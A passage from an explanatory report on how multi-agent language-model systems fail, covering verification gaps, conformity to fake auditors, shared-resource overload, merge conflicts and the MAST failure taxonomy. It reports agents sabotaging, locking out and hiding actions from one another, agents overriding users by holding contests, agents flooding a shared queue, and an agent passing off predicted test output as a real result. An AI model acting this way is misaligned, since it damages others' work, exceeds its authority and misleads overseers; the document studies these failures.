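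The volunteer's dilemma would predict the difference between telling everyone and naming one coder. Both instructions stressed the safety of the whole system and allowed coders to change one another's work, so extra emphasis on safety doesn't explain the difference.

The explanation fits a second task less well. In that task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Teams again scored below single agents, by 12 to 17 points with four models and by 3 with Mythos Preview. But testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share not clearly different from zero. All the models in the study were versions of Claude. The sepsis result is good evidence that dividing up a task can leave the whole unchecked, but it doesn't show how common this is across tasks or developers.

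### Auditors that existed only in the prompt

The bystander effect occurs when people are less likely to help because others are present. Shehata and Li (2026) tested three language models for it in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Each model had to follow three linked facts through a log to find an identification number, and the prompt suggested a wrong one. The prompt also described between zero and five named but nonexistent auditors who would evaluate the answer and correct any errors.

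When the prompt announced one auditor, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 with one set of texts, accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. When the prompt announced two or more auditors, it also included a claim that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong number. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell from 100% to 23% with software bug reports as the background. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed.

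These results are better evidence of conformity than of reduced effort. Shehata and Li conclude that the auditors' claimed agreement caused the drop in accuracy, not their presence. Accuracy also recovered slightly, from 23% with two auditors to 37% with five, whereas a bystander effect should grow with the crowd. The finding still matters for a pipeline, because a reviewer that reads "two reviewers have approved this" may adopt their verdict even if it has worked out the right answer itself.

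Taken together, the experiments support two other explanations better than they support free-riding. One is that agents skip a check because it falls outside their assigned task, and the other is that they accept a conclusion because others seem to have reached it.

### Checks in simulated companies

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen risks that arise when agents divide a company's work. One is a "verification vacuum", in which a required check has no clear owner, each participant's record refers to another participant, and there is no evidence that anyone did the check. The term does not cover a check that someone completed but got wrong. A case caught in a verification vacuum either closes with every signature in place or circulates indefinitely. In the paper's example, agents for procurement, legal and finance pass a difficult contract around until the approval chain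 signs it, although nobody has reviewed the exception it needs.

Ma and colleagues built simulated workplaces for five of the thirteen risks, each with its own roles, policies and records, and ran ten language models in each. They did not simulate the verification vacuum, so they did not measure how often it occurs. But several of the workplaces show what agents do when a check is available and no agent is explicitly assigned to do it.

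In one workplace, an employee's assistant asks a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security a harmless planning question. The specialist can read records that the employee isn't allowed to see, and it can ask the assistant who wants the information and what that person may see. In 90 runs, no specialist asked what the employee was allowed to see, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 (78%). The assistant could have removed the restricted information, but it passed on 70 of the 73 improper disclosures it received. In the 30 human-resources runs, pay never reached the employee but performance ratings did in 21, so the agents apparently followed their own sense of what is private.

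Each of the two agents could assume that the other had handled permissions. However, Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a vulnerable setup, in which the specialist trusted the assistant as a colleague and had instructions to give complete answers, so the rate does not apply to office assistants in general.

In another workplace, five service agents could each give a customer up to 20 dollars. The staff handbook limited the total to 40 dollars a quarter, but no program enforced the limit. Looking up past payments took six simulated minutes, and the target for handling a whole request ranged from six to ten. The total went over the limit in 47 of 60 runs, and the agents looked up past payments less often under stronger pressure to perform. Missed checks don't explain every case. In one run the customer had already received 40 dollars when the billing agent read the total and paid 10 more.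 The next agent read 50 and paid another 15. Both agents checked the total and ignored it, so it is hard to call them faultless.

An approver can also rely on a review that didn't check what the approver thinks it did. In a third workplace, an orchestrator had to choose one of three agents to review a contract. The decisive clause broke company policies that only the legal agent could read, but the orchestrator chose another reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62%). It then summarised the review in a form with no space for the reviewer's identity, and the approver was told who had done the review in only 9 runs. An approver who saw a completed review usually couldn't tell that the reviewer had no way to find the problem. When the orchestrator's instructions contained no deadline pressure, the rate of wrong choices fell by about 57 percentage points.

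Later stages sometimes catch what earlier ones miss. In one workplace, agents wrote to a customer about a discount that nobody had approved. Errors about the discount's status arose in 96 runs, and the workflow stopped 60 of them before they reached the customer. The agent that decided whether to send the email stopped 35 of those 60.

Ma and colleagues also had a language model audit 100 recorded runs from other agent systems. In one, an agent reported that it couldn't yet test a repair because a library "still needed installation", and it included the output it expected from the test. The planning agent took this for a real result and declared the repair verified. The planner misread the message, so this is at least partly a component fault, but the handoff made the mistake easy because the prediction arrived in the same form as a real result.

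### Owners, evidence and different kinds of check

The volunteer's dilemma and the sepsis experiment both support giving each required check one named owner. In the shop, the approver could be responsible for placing a test order before accepting any change. The owner also needs the power to act on what it finds, as the safety lead had when it could change any file.

A human owner also needs time, and Romanchuk and Bondar see only three ways to deal with overload. A company can limit the agents to as many changes as people can understand, which in the example means 24 a day instead of 240. It can make someone responsible for a batch of changes, or for a whole system, instead of for each change. Or it can let the system release software on its own authority and accept liability for the results, which few legal frameworks yet cover. The first option slows the company down, the second makes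 it accept risks it can judge only in bulk, and the third leaves no person who answers for each decision.

If a check has a single owner who misses 10% of defects, 10% get through. A company can keep several reviewers without recreating the gap by making each responsible for a different check. If it wants two reviewers to do the same check, it can have each work without seeing the other's verdict, so that neither can copy it.

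The last stage should also require evidence that the check took place. The release program in the shop could refuse any change without a receipt from a test order, produced by the test system and marked with the exact version of the software. An agent can write "tests: pass" without running a test, but if agents can't write receipts, a receipt shows that the test ran. The last stage can also see from a missing receipt that nobody has checked, which is information it lacks in the volunteer's dilemma.

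Ma and colleagues tested repairs of this kind. In the workplace with the specialists, the system sent the employee's permissions along with the question. None of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, and the employee still got an answer in all 20. In a workplace where reviewers had tended to believe a vice-president's wrong account of a service outage, the repair required an independent check of the evidence before the official report. None of the 20 new reports repeated the false claim. Across all five workplaces, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 new runs. The tests used only one model. New audits also found other possible problems in 30 of the runs, so the repairs mostly fixed the failures they targeted but did not make the workflows reliable overall.

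Evidence that a check ran doesn't show that it was the right check. The writer in the shop had real evidence of a test, but the test covered only one module. Someone has to work out which checks the whole system needs, for instance through a hazard analysis of the pipeline, before anyone can assign owners to them.

The usual remedy for shared errors is to use different models, which helps to the extent that the models fail differently. Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shehata and Li got mixed results. On one set of texts, with five declared auditors, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64% when all five were also Gemini and 87% when the group was mixed. But GPT-5.4 did better on those texts with auditors of its own kind (62%) than with five Claude auditors (43%).

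Varying what the reviewers see and do may matter more than varying the models. Models from three companies would all have missed the shop's error if each had read only the changed lines, because the order page wasn't in them. Test orders don't depend on anyone's reading of the code. If they caught nine in ten of the defects that all three reviewers missed, the share that got through would fall from 5.01% to about 0.5%, lower than any number of extra readers could bring it.

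## What goes wrong when agents share a resource or a workspace without coordinating?

In a verification gap, each agent leaves a job to the others. Agents can also fail by all doing the same thing at once. A step that makes sense for one agent can overload a shared resource, such as a job queue, a code base or a team of human helpers, if every agent does the same.

Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts one job a minute, and each free place goes to whichever agent asks first. An agent that asks every second will nearly always beat agents that ask once a minute, so each agent gains by asking more often. When all ten ask 30 times a second, each still gets about one place in ten, but the queue has to answer 18,000 requests for every job it accepts. An agent that slowed down alone would lose places to the others. If answering requests uses up capacity that the jobs need, all ten also get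 fewer jobs done than they would at one request a minute.

In an experiment for its August 2026 post on multi-agent systems, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up background programs that asked the system 30 times a second to take their jobs. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Nearly all of that traffic was wasted, but Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs would have got through with slower polling, so it's unclear how many the flood of requests kept out.

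Each agent had the task of getting its jobs through, and it did what worked best given what the others were doing. But many engineers would regard 30 requests a second as abuse of a shared system. If the specification implicitly forbids that rate, every agent violated it.

### Copies that make the same choice

Overload is more likely when the agents run on the same model, because they tend to choose the same option at the same time. When 30 of Anthropic's agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible and would have caused no trouble if only one agent had chosen it. If the 30 agents had each picked at random from a hundred suitable names, each would have had only a 25% chance of picking the same name as another agent.

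Agents that can communicate don't always coordinate. Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. The agents could have shared what they learned, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Better reasoning may not solve this problem, because copies that reason equally well from the same information can still make the same choice. Like the dining philosophers, they need something to tell them apart, such as a random number or a serial number, or an outsider who assigns each a different option. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, but the branch names show that it can be too little to make agents choose differently when one option is an obvious favourite.

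Similarity helps agents when they need to choose alike, as Anthropic's sellers did when they matched prices, but hurts them when they need to choose differently. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than its test groups, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

### Eighty agents in one code base

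In the game-building experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which had to be merged into the main version.

The share of pull requests that merged fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 requests but closed few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Anthropic tried prescribing the teams' roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

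The chance that a request conflicts with another rises with the number of competing requests, even if every agent stays just as careful. If any two requests conflict with probability 2%, a request has a 17% chance of at least one conflict when it competes with 9 others and an 80% chance when it competes with 79.

Newer models merged most of their requests. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so because their agents hardly worked together, with the typical agent writing almost all of every file it touched. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while editing one another's files relatively often. Staying in separate files prevents conflicts, but it doesn't ensure that the files work together. The merge rate also doesn't measure quality, since the games were poor with every model, which Anthropic attributes to the models' lack of taste.

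Agents can share a workspace more easily when they don't depend on one another's results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and some built tools and specialised. In the parts of the code that a set of independent agents also searched, both groups cost about the same per flaw, so the forum did no obvious harm there.

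### Why a partner made programmers worse

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a pair of agents on the same 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two compatible features to an open-source library, which usually means changing the same or interdependent code. In the solo version, one agent wrote both features. In the paired version, each agent wrote one feature in its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time but could not see each other's copy. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features.

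| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks. Khatua and colleagues summarise the loss as 30%, 41% or about 50%, depending on the measure and the models. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, though each extra agent presumably also meant one more feature that had to work.

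Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send each other messages. This reduced merge conflicts for most models, but it did not help GPT-5 or Claude pairs solve more tasks. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages, while Claude pairs solved 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

Khatua and colleagues attribute this to the agents agreeing on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one task, two agents extended a function that groups items. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent's feature required the function to ignore capitalization by default. Its partner reported the opposite default, and neither noticed the contradiction. The prompt may have encouraged the focus on line numbers, because it stressed exact line ranges and preventing merge conflicts.

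Many of these failures are not interaction failures in the strict sense. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 32% to an agent not doing what it had promised, which is a component fault. In another 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out. The protocol made both kinds of mistake harder to catch, since an agent could not check claims about code it couldn't see. The researchers suggest that agents paste the relevant lines into their messages so that the partner can check a promise. The models tested were from 2025, and Anthropic's results suggest that newer ones avoid at least the merge conflicts.

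### Patches that pass alone and fail together

Two correct changes can also break a program when merged, even if their text doesn't conflict. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a shop's price lookups by keeping a copy of each price, and has the existing update function delete the copy whenever the price changes. Another agent, starting from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once. The merged program still quotes 100 after a price has dropped to 80, because the new function doesn't delete the copies.

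Xia and colleagues count a failure as interference only if a test passes with each change alone and fails with both together. In their tasks, an agent had to use one of 12 real functions from Django, a widely used web framework, while a script changed how that function worked. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short message describing the finished change, the combined code worked in 89 of 108 runs (82%). These messages were accurate and complete, but messages that agents write themselves partway through a job may not be.

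By contrast, the same test found interference in only one of 834 runs when it used real history. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes that Django's developers had made. Their first count was misleadingly high, partly because they had run each change alone against only its own tests. This missed changes that broke the other task's tests by themselves, which is an ordinary component fault. Neither rate shows how often parallel agents interfere in practice, because the constructed tasks guarantee a clash of assumptions, while developers had probably removed most such clashes from the real pairs during review.

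### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents that share a system can also be given instructions that can't all be satisfied. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and some locked the others out or disguised what they were doing. What happened next depended on the model:

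- **Mythos 5:** 98% of the episodes ended in a truce to which all three agents agreed.
- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:** most episodes ended when one agent won by force, or never settled.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview:** most conflicts settled within two hours.

Some Mythos agents first won by force and then reversed what they had done, so an episode that ended in a truce was not necessarily peaceful.

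The conflict came from the instructions, and no agent was at fault for it. At most one of the three could succeed, however well the agents behaved, and even a truce left at least two people without the program they had asked for. But the agents were at fault for the escalation. Nobody had told them to sabotage anything, and a request to rewrite a program surely implies a duty not to damage other people's work. The difference between models also supports blaming the agents. The escalation reinforced itself, since an agent that defends its own version by removing a rival's gives the rival a reason to do the same.

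Even when agents resolve a conflict peacefully, they may exceed their authority. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up their own tasks, although the agents' users had not agreed to a contest. One agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but probably favoured its own language. Other agents stopped, explained the clash and asked for a human to intervene, which is the better response when the instructions themselves conflict.

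### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. An unsure car may ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed, then wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

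Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended the service. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of them were at dark lights, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

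Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it had, but a made-up example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next car to ask waits 15 minutes. Each waiting car may also block a street and cause other cars to need help.

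Fortune (2025) describes videos in which cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars.

Waymo's account describes an interaction failure in which each car, as designed, asked when it was unsure and waited for an answer. Waymo had adopted this rule when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. Better software in a single car would not have prevented the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to untangle if the company treats each car as independent. But he also argues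 that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably falls short of the level of automation Waymo claims. If the specification forbids such pauses, every car that made one was at fault.

### Limits, delays, locks and schedules

A rate limit is the obvious remedy for the flooded queue. If the queue ignores any agent that has asked within the last ten seconds, polling 30 times a second gains nothing over polling every ten seconds. The queue must enforce the limit, because an agent that restrains itself loses its place to those that don't. The limit on each agent also needs adjusting as more agents join.

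Waymo reduced the need for these requests by marking areas that have lost power, which gives its cars more context when they meet a dark traffic light. A cap alone would have left waiting cars without the answers they needed. Waymo also added an alert to tell staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

Random delays separate agents that would otherwise keep colliding, as the two copies of the Call ASAP phone feature did. If 30 agents each retry after a random wait of 1 to 10 seconds, any one of them has only a 5% chance that no other agent retries in the same second. If the range doubles after each collision, that chance rises to 91% after five doublings, when the range reaches 320 seconds. The delay should come from a random-number generator, because copies of one model that choose their own "random" delays may well choose the same one.

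A lock lets one agent at a time use a shared file, and the others wait until it releases the lock. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, tried locks with agents that coordinated through a shared file. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Even careful agents would slow this much if each needed the lock for a third of its working time, because only three could then make progress. Cursor wrote in another post about the trial that more prompting didn't help. A method without locks reduced the waiting but didn't end the confusion.

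Agents can also announce their work before they start. In a project described by an engineer at Anthropic, each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. This prevents duplicated work only if there are separate tasks to claim. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, all 16 agents on that project ran into the same bug while compiling Linux. The extra agents didn't help until the engineer had each one work on different files and used an established compiler for the rest.

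A planner can go further and divide the work before the agents begin. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a planner on a change like the shop's, in which one agent switches an amount from dollars to cents while another writes code that uses it. The planner gave each agent its own files, told the second agent about the coming change, and merged that change first. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs produced working code, compared with none of 15 without coordination. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file was no better than no coordination. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, the planner succeeded in three of five runs.

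Muku built both the planner and the test. The test also can't separate the effect of planning early from the effect of telling the agent exactly what would change, and the results of Xia and colleagues suggest that the information alone accounts for much of the effect. The planner also relies on people to list beforehand which files each task will touch. In a large project, nobody may know that until the work starts, and working it out automatically remains an open problem.

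## How common are interaction failures in multi-agent language-model systems?

Researchers deliberately created the conditions for most of the failures described so far. Hasan and BusiReddyGari chose a puzzle in which deadlock is a known danger, and Xia and colleagues changed a function while an agent was writing code that used it. Such experiments show how a failure arises and how often it occurs under the chosen conditions, but not how many of the failures on ordinary tasks are interaction failures. Measuring that requires many runs on ordinary tasks and a consistent way to classify the failures.

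*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the MAST taxonomy, which puts checking failures in their own group, along with a set of runs from seven open-source frameworks. These frameworks are either toolkits for building agent teams or ready-made teams. The tasks included writing small games, solving mathematics problems and using simulated email and music apps. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank the frameworks because the tasks differed.

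### Labelling 1,642 runs

Six experts first studied about 150 runs from five of the frameworks, each spending more than 20 hours on the work. The runs averaged over 15,000 lines of text. The experts began without a list of failure types and noted what went wrong until they found no new types of failure in further runs.

To make the definitions usable by others, three annotators then separately labelled the same five runs in each of three rounds. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.79 on two frameworks that had not been used to write the definitions.

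OpenAI's model o1 labelled the full set, using the definitions and a few examples. It matched the experts on 94% of individual judgements, but agreement was high partly because most failure modes are absent from most runs. The published measures imply that the experts marked only about 16% of the possible labels as present, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 84% of the time. More usefully, o1 found 77% of the failures that the experts found, and the experts agreed with 83% of those it reported.

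Early versions of the paper covered about 200 runs and the October 2025 version covers 1,642, so percentages quoted from the early versions can differ from the current ones. Three frameworks (AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev) account for 1,357 of the 1,642 runs, or 83%, while three others account for only 30 each.

### Sorting the 14 failure modes

The table groups MAST's 14 failure modes into system design issues (44.2% of labels), inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) and task verification (23.5%). One run can have several labels, but the shares add up to about 100%, so they must be shares of all the labels assigned. The 15.7% for repeated steps therefore doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs contained them.

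The last column, which is not part of MAST, sorts the modes into three groups by their published definitions. The first group is the modes that need a second agent. Of the rest, those that depend on a rule the designer sets, such as when to stop or who checks, count as design choices, and the others count as one agent's mistake. Nobody has tested this sorting against the runs.

| MAST group | Failure mode | Share of labels | Sorting |
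|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | One agent's mistake |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | One agent's mistake |
| System design | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% | One agent's mistake |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | Design choice |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Design choice |
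| Misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Needs two agents |
| Misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Needs two agents |
| Misalignment | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | One agent's mistake |
| Misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% | Needs two agents |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Needs two agents |
| Misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | One agent's mistake |
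| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Design choice |
| Verification | Missing or incomplete check | 8.2% | Design choice |
| Verification | Incorrect check | 9.1% | One agent's mistake |

Under this sorting, mistakes by a single agent account for 58.7% of the labels, design choices for 29.6%, and modes that need two agents for about 11.8%. The most common mode in the misalignment group is an agent reasoning one way and acting another, which can happen with only one agent. That mode and drifting away from the task together make up nearly two-thirds of the group.

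Cemri and colleagues would dispute some of these placements, because they attribute many disobeyed specifications to the system's design. They asked ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a word game that picks a new word each day. They explicitly told it not to use a fixed list of words, but it wrote a program with one. Some agent in ChatDev may never have received that instruction, in which case the design is to blame. But any agent that received it and wrote the list anyway broke its specification.

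### How much could be interaction failure?

A failure that needs two agents is not necessarily an interaction failure. An agent can only ignore a colleague's warning if it has a colleague, but the agent is still at fault. What matters is whether every component could have met its own specification, and in five of the modes this is possible:

- not recognising when to stop (12.4%)
- a missing or incomplete check (8.2%)
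- not asking for clarification (6.8%)
- stopping too early (6.2%)
- withholding information (0.85%)

For example, a missing check may be a verification gap, and a scheduler may cut a discussion short by correctly enforcing a turn limit. Each of the other nine modes either is one agent's mistake or suggests that a program malfunctioned, as when the conversation history is unexpectedly lost.

The five modes add up to about 34% of the labels, which is the maximum share that could be interaction failures in the strict sense. The true share could be far lower, since none of the definitions requires every component to have met its specification. MAST defines the largest of the five as a failure to recognize the criteria for stopping. If the designers gave the agents those criteria, the agents were at fault, and the maximum falls to about 22%.

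A later study, *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026), suggests that the misalignment labels overstate how often agents misunderstand one another. Ishfaq and Melo wanted to turn the labeled runs into training exercises about what a partner knows. Of the 423 runs with a misalignment label in their first inventory, 258 came from AG2's mathematics tasks, where the solver's only partner is a program that executes its code and has no beliefs to misjudge. They checked eight of these runs, found this problem in all eight, and excluded all 258.

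They then examined 242 runs with a misalignment label from other frameworks. Only 39 (16%) clearly showed an agent acting without regard to what another knew or intended, and 21 more were ambiguous. In one of the clear cases, a supervisor kept supplying passwords to an agent that had asked for an access token, but even that looks more like the supervisor's mistake than an interaction failure.

MAST's scope also affects its shares, which probably overstate how much of all failure comes from design and coordination. Cemri and colleagues deliberately focused on patterns that better design, coordination or checking could improve, and they acknowledge that some failures stem from basic limits of the models, such as invented facts. MAST has no mode, for example, for an agent that gets the mathematics wrong.

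But MAST can also miss interaction failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies three cases in which groups of agents made poor forecasts for prediction markets. Two matched MAST's categories. In the third, the agents' efforts to reach consensus drew their forecasts towards the midpoint, which fitted no single MAST mode. Agents that each move a little towards the others may all be behaving reasonably, so a strict count should include this sort of failure.

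### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues used MAST to choose two fixes for ChatDev, without changing its model, GPT-4o. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a step that checked the program against the task's overall objective raised it by 15.6%.

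If these figures are percentage points on the test of 30 programs, they amount to about three and five extra programs. Chance could explain much of a gain that small if ChatDev attempted each program only once. The first repair changed the protocol to fix a component fault, because the product officer had broken its role specification. A successful protocol repair therefore doesn't prove that the original failure was an interaction failure.

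Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST, and they compare agent teams to organisations that fail even though their members are capable. The repairs partly support this argument, because success rose without a better model. But the choice of model also mattered in their comparisons. In the MetaGPT framework, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the framework had mixed effects. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the design and misalignment groups, but 1.56 times as many in verification.

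### Failed discussions

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) studies groups of three, five or seven agents that discuss a question until they agree. The agents were built on open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. In most of the tests, they first answered separately, then saw one another's answers and explanations and could revise, with up to five rounds in total. Of 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and Pitre and colleagues classified the 3,211 of these that went beyond the first round.

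In 59.6% of the failed discussions, the agents settled on an answer too early. A more specific label, "social convergence without verification", applied to 32.8% and means that agents agreed because others did. These are shares of failed runs, and one run can have several labels, so they can't be compared directly with MAST's percentages, which are shares of labels.

An error that is common in failed discussions may be just as common in successful ones, so Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful discussions. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successes and 71% of comparable failures, which suggests that it matters. But some of that gap may come from the labelling method, because the prompt used to label failures presupposed a failure, while the model that labelled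 the successes didn't know the outcome.

The agents' recorded answers offer a way round the labels. On the six sets of questions that didn't involve programming, the discussions went as follows:

| First majority | Final answer | Share of discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Right | Right | 35.0% |

Discussion corrected a wrong majority nearly six times as often as it led a correct majority to a wrong answer. Only about 8% of the failures began with a correct majority. In about 31% of the failures (13.5% of discussions), a minority had the right answer at the start and the group overrode it. The remaining six in ten or so apparently began with no correct answer in the group, though a few of those groups may still have failed to combine what their members knew.

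So agents talked each other out of the truth in at most about four in ten of these failures. Adding agents made this kind of failure more common and did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate. The group overrode a correct minority in 11.4% of discussions with three agents and 17.7% with seven. Giving the agents access to evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

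Whether overriding the minority counts as an interaction failure depends on the specification. An agent can reasonably follow the others, as the nine agents choosing between A and B did, but not if its instructions require it to check the evidence before changing its mind.

### Format errors and faulty tools

Some multi-agent systems fail because a model makes formatting errors. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt more than 20 published multi-agent methods in one code base to compare them fairly. One method, AgentVerse, starts by asking a model to recruit a team of a set size and list its members in a fixed format. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, format errors caused 22%, 53% and 57% of the failures on three sets of questions.

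A model that breaks a required format has failed its specification, so these are component faults, although a more tolerant program might have accepted the answer. Huang and colleagues chose this case for its unusually poor results, so it is not typical. In a second analysis, which used a much stronger model, GPT-4.1, agents with web search and other tools failed on 66% of a set of assistant tasks. Errors in using the tools accounted for 45.0% of those failures and wrong final answers for 36.7%, so component faults still look like the main cause.

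The same experiments show that the measured failure rate depends on how answers are marked. AgentVerse scored 79.0% on a mathematics test when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% when a simple text-matching rule did. Human judges agreed with the language model more than 98% of the time, and with the best of the rules only 65% of the time. A researcher who used the simple rule would have tried to explain many correct runs as failures.

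### Situations built to allow interaction failures

Interaction failures look more common in studies that set out to provoke them, such as *EAIR*, or that focus on group behaviour, such as *CooperBench*. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested agents that compete for shared resources, pass work along a chain or decide as a group. The agents showed collusion-like behaviour and conformity with "non-trivial frequency" over repeated trials, without being instructed to. The researchers conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent such risks, which matters to anyone who tests agents one at a time. But operators can't infer from these chosen settings how often the same behaviour will occur in an office, where fewer workflows may contain the conditions for it.

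### Newer models and real deployments

The models in MAST's data include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama 7B, all of which far stronger models have since replaced. Later studies have applied the taxonomy to newer systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used it on investigations by Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared failed runs with successful ones:

| Model | Incorrect checks in failed runs | Incorrect checks in successful runs |
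|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Repeated steps, the most common failure mode in MAST, hardly distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so some repetition is probably part of exploring a problem. A failure mode that appears often therefore doesn't necessarily cause many failures. The study also presents overall shares as results from its own runs, but several match MAST's published figures to the decimal. These are probably MAST's numbers, so they don't count as a replication.

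The mix of failures also depends on the type of system. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared MAST's failure modes with their own runs, in which agents act for different people and keep separate records. They conclude that loss of history, conversation resets and repeated steps, which make up about a fifth of MAST's labels, don't arise in the same way when each agent holds its own context. Other failures appeared only because the agents acted for different people or had private information.

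It isn't clear whether interaction failures become rarer as models improve. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, newer models had fewer merge conflicts, but in the sepsis experiment, the gap between a team and a single agent was largest for the most capable model. A better model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so interaction failures could make up a larger share of all failures even if their number doesn't change.

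Automated labels remain a weak point in the newer work. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, three additional language models judged the same final answers against the same correct ones but disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. Different models also failed in different ways, so runs from one model are a poor guide to how another will fail.

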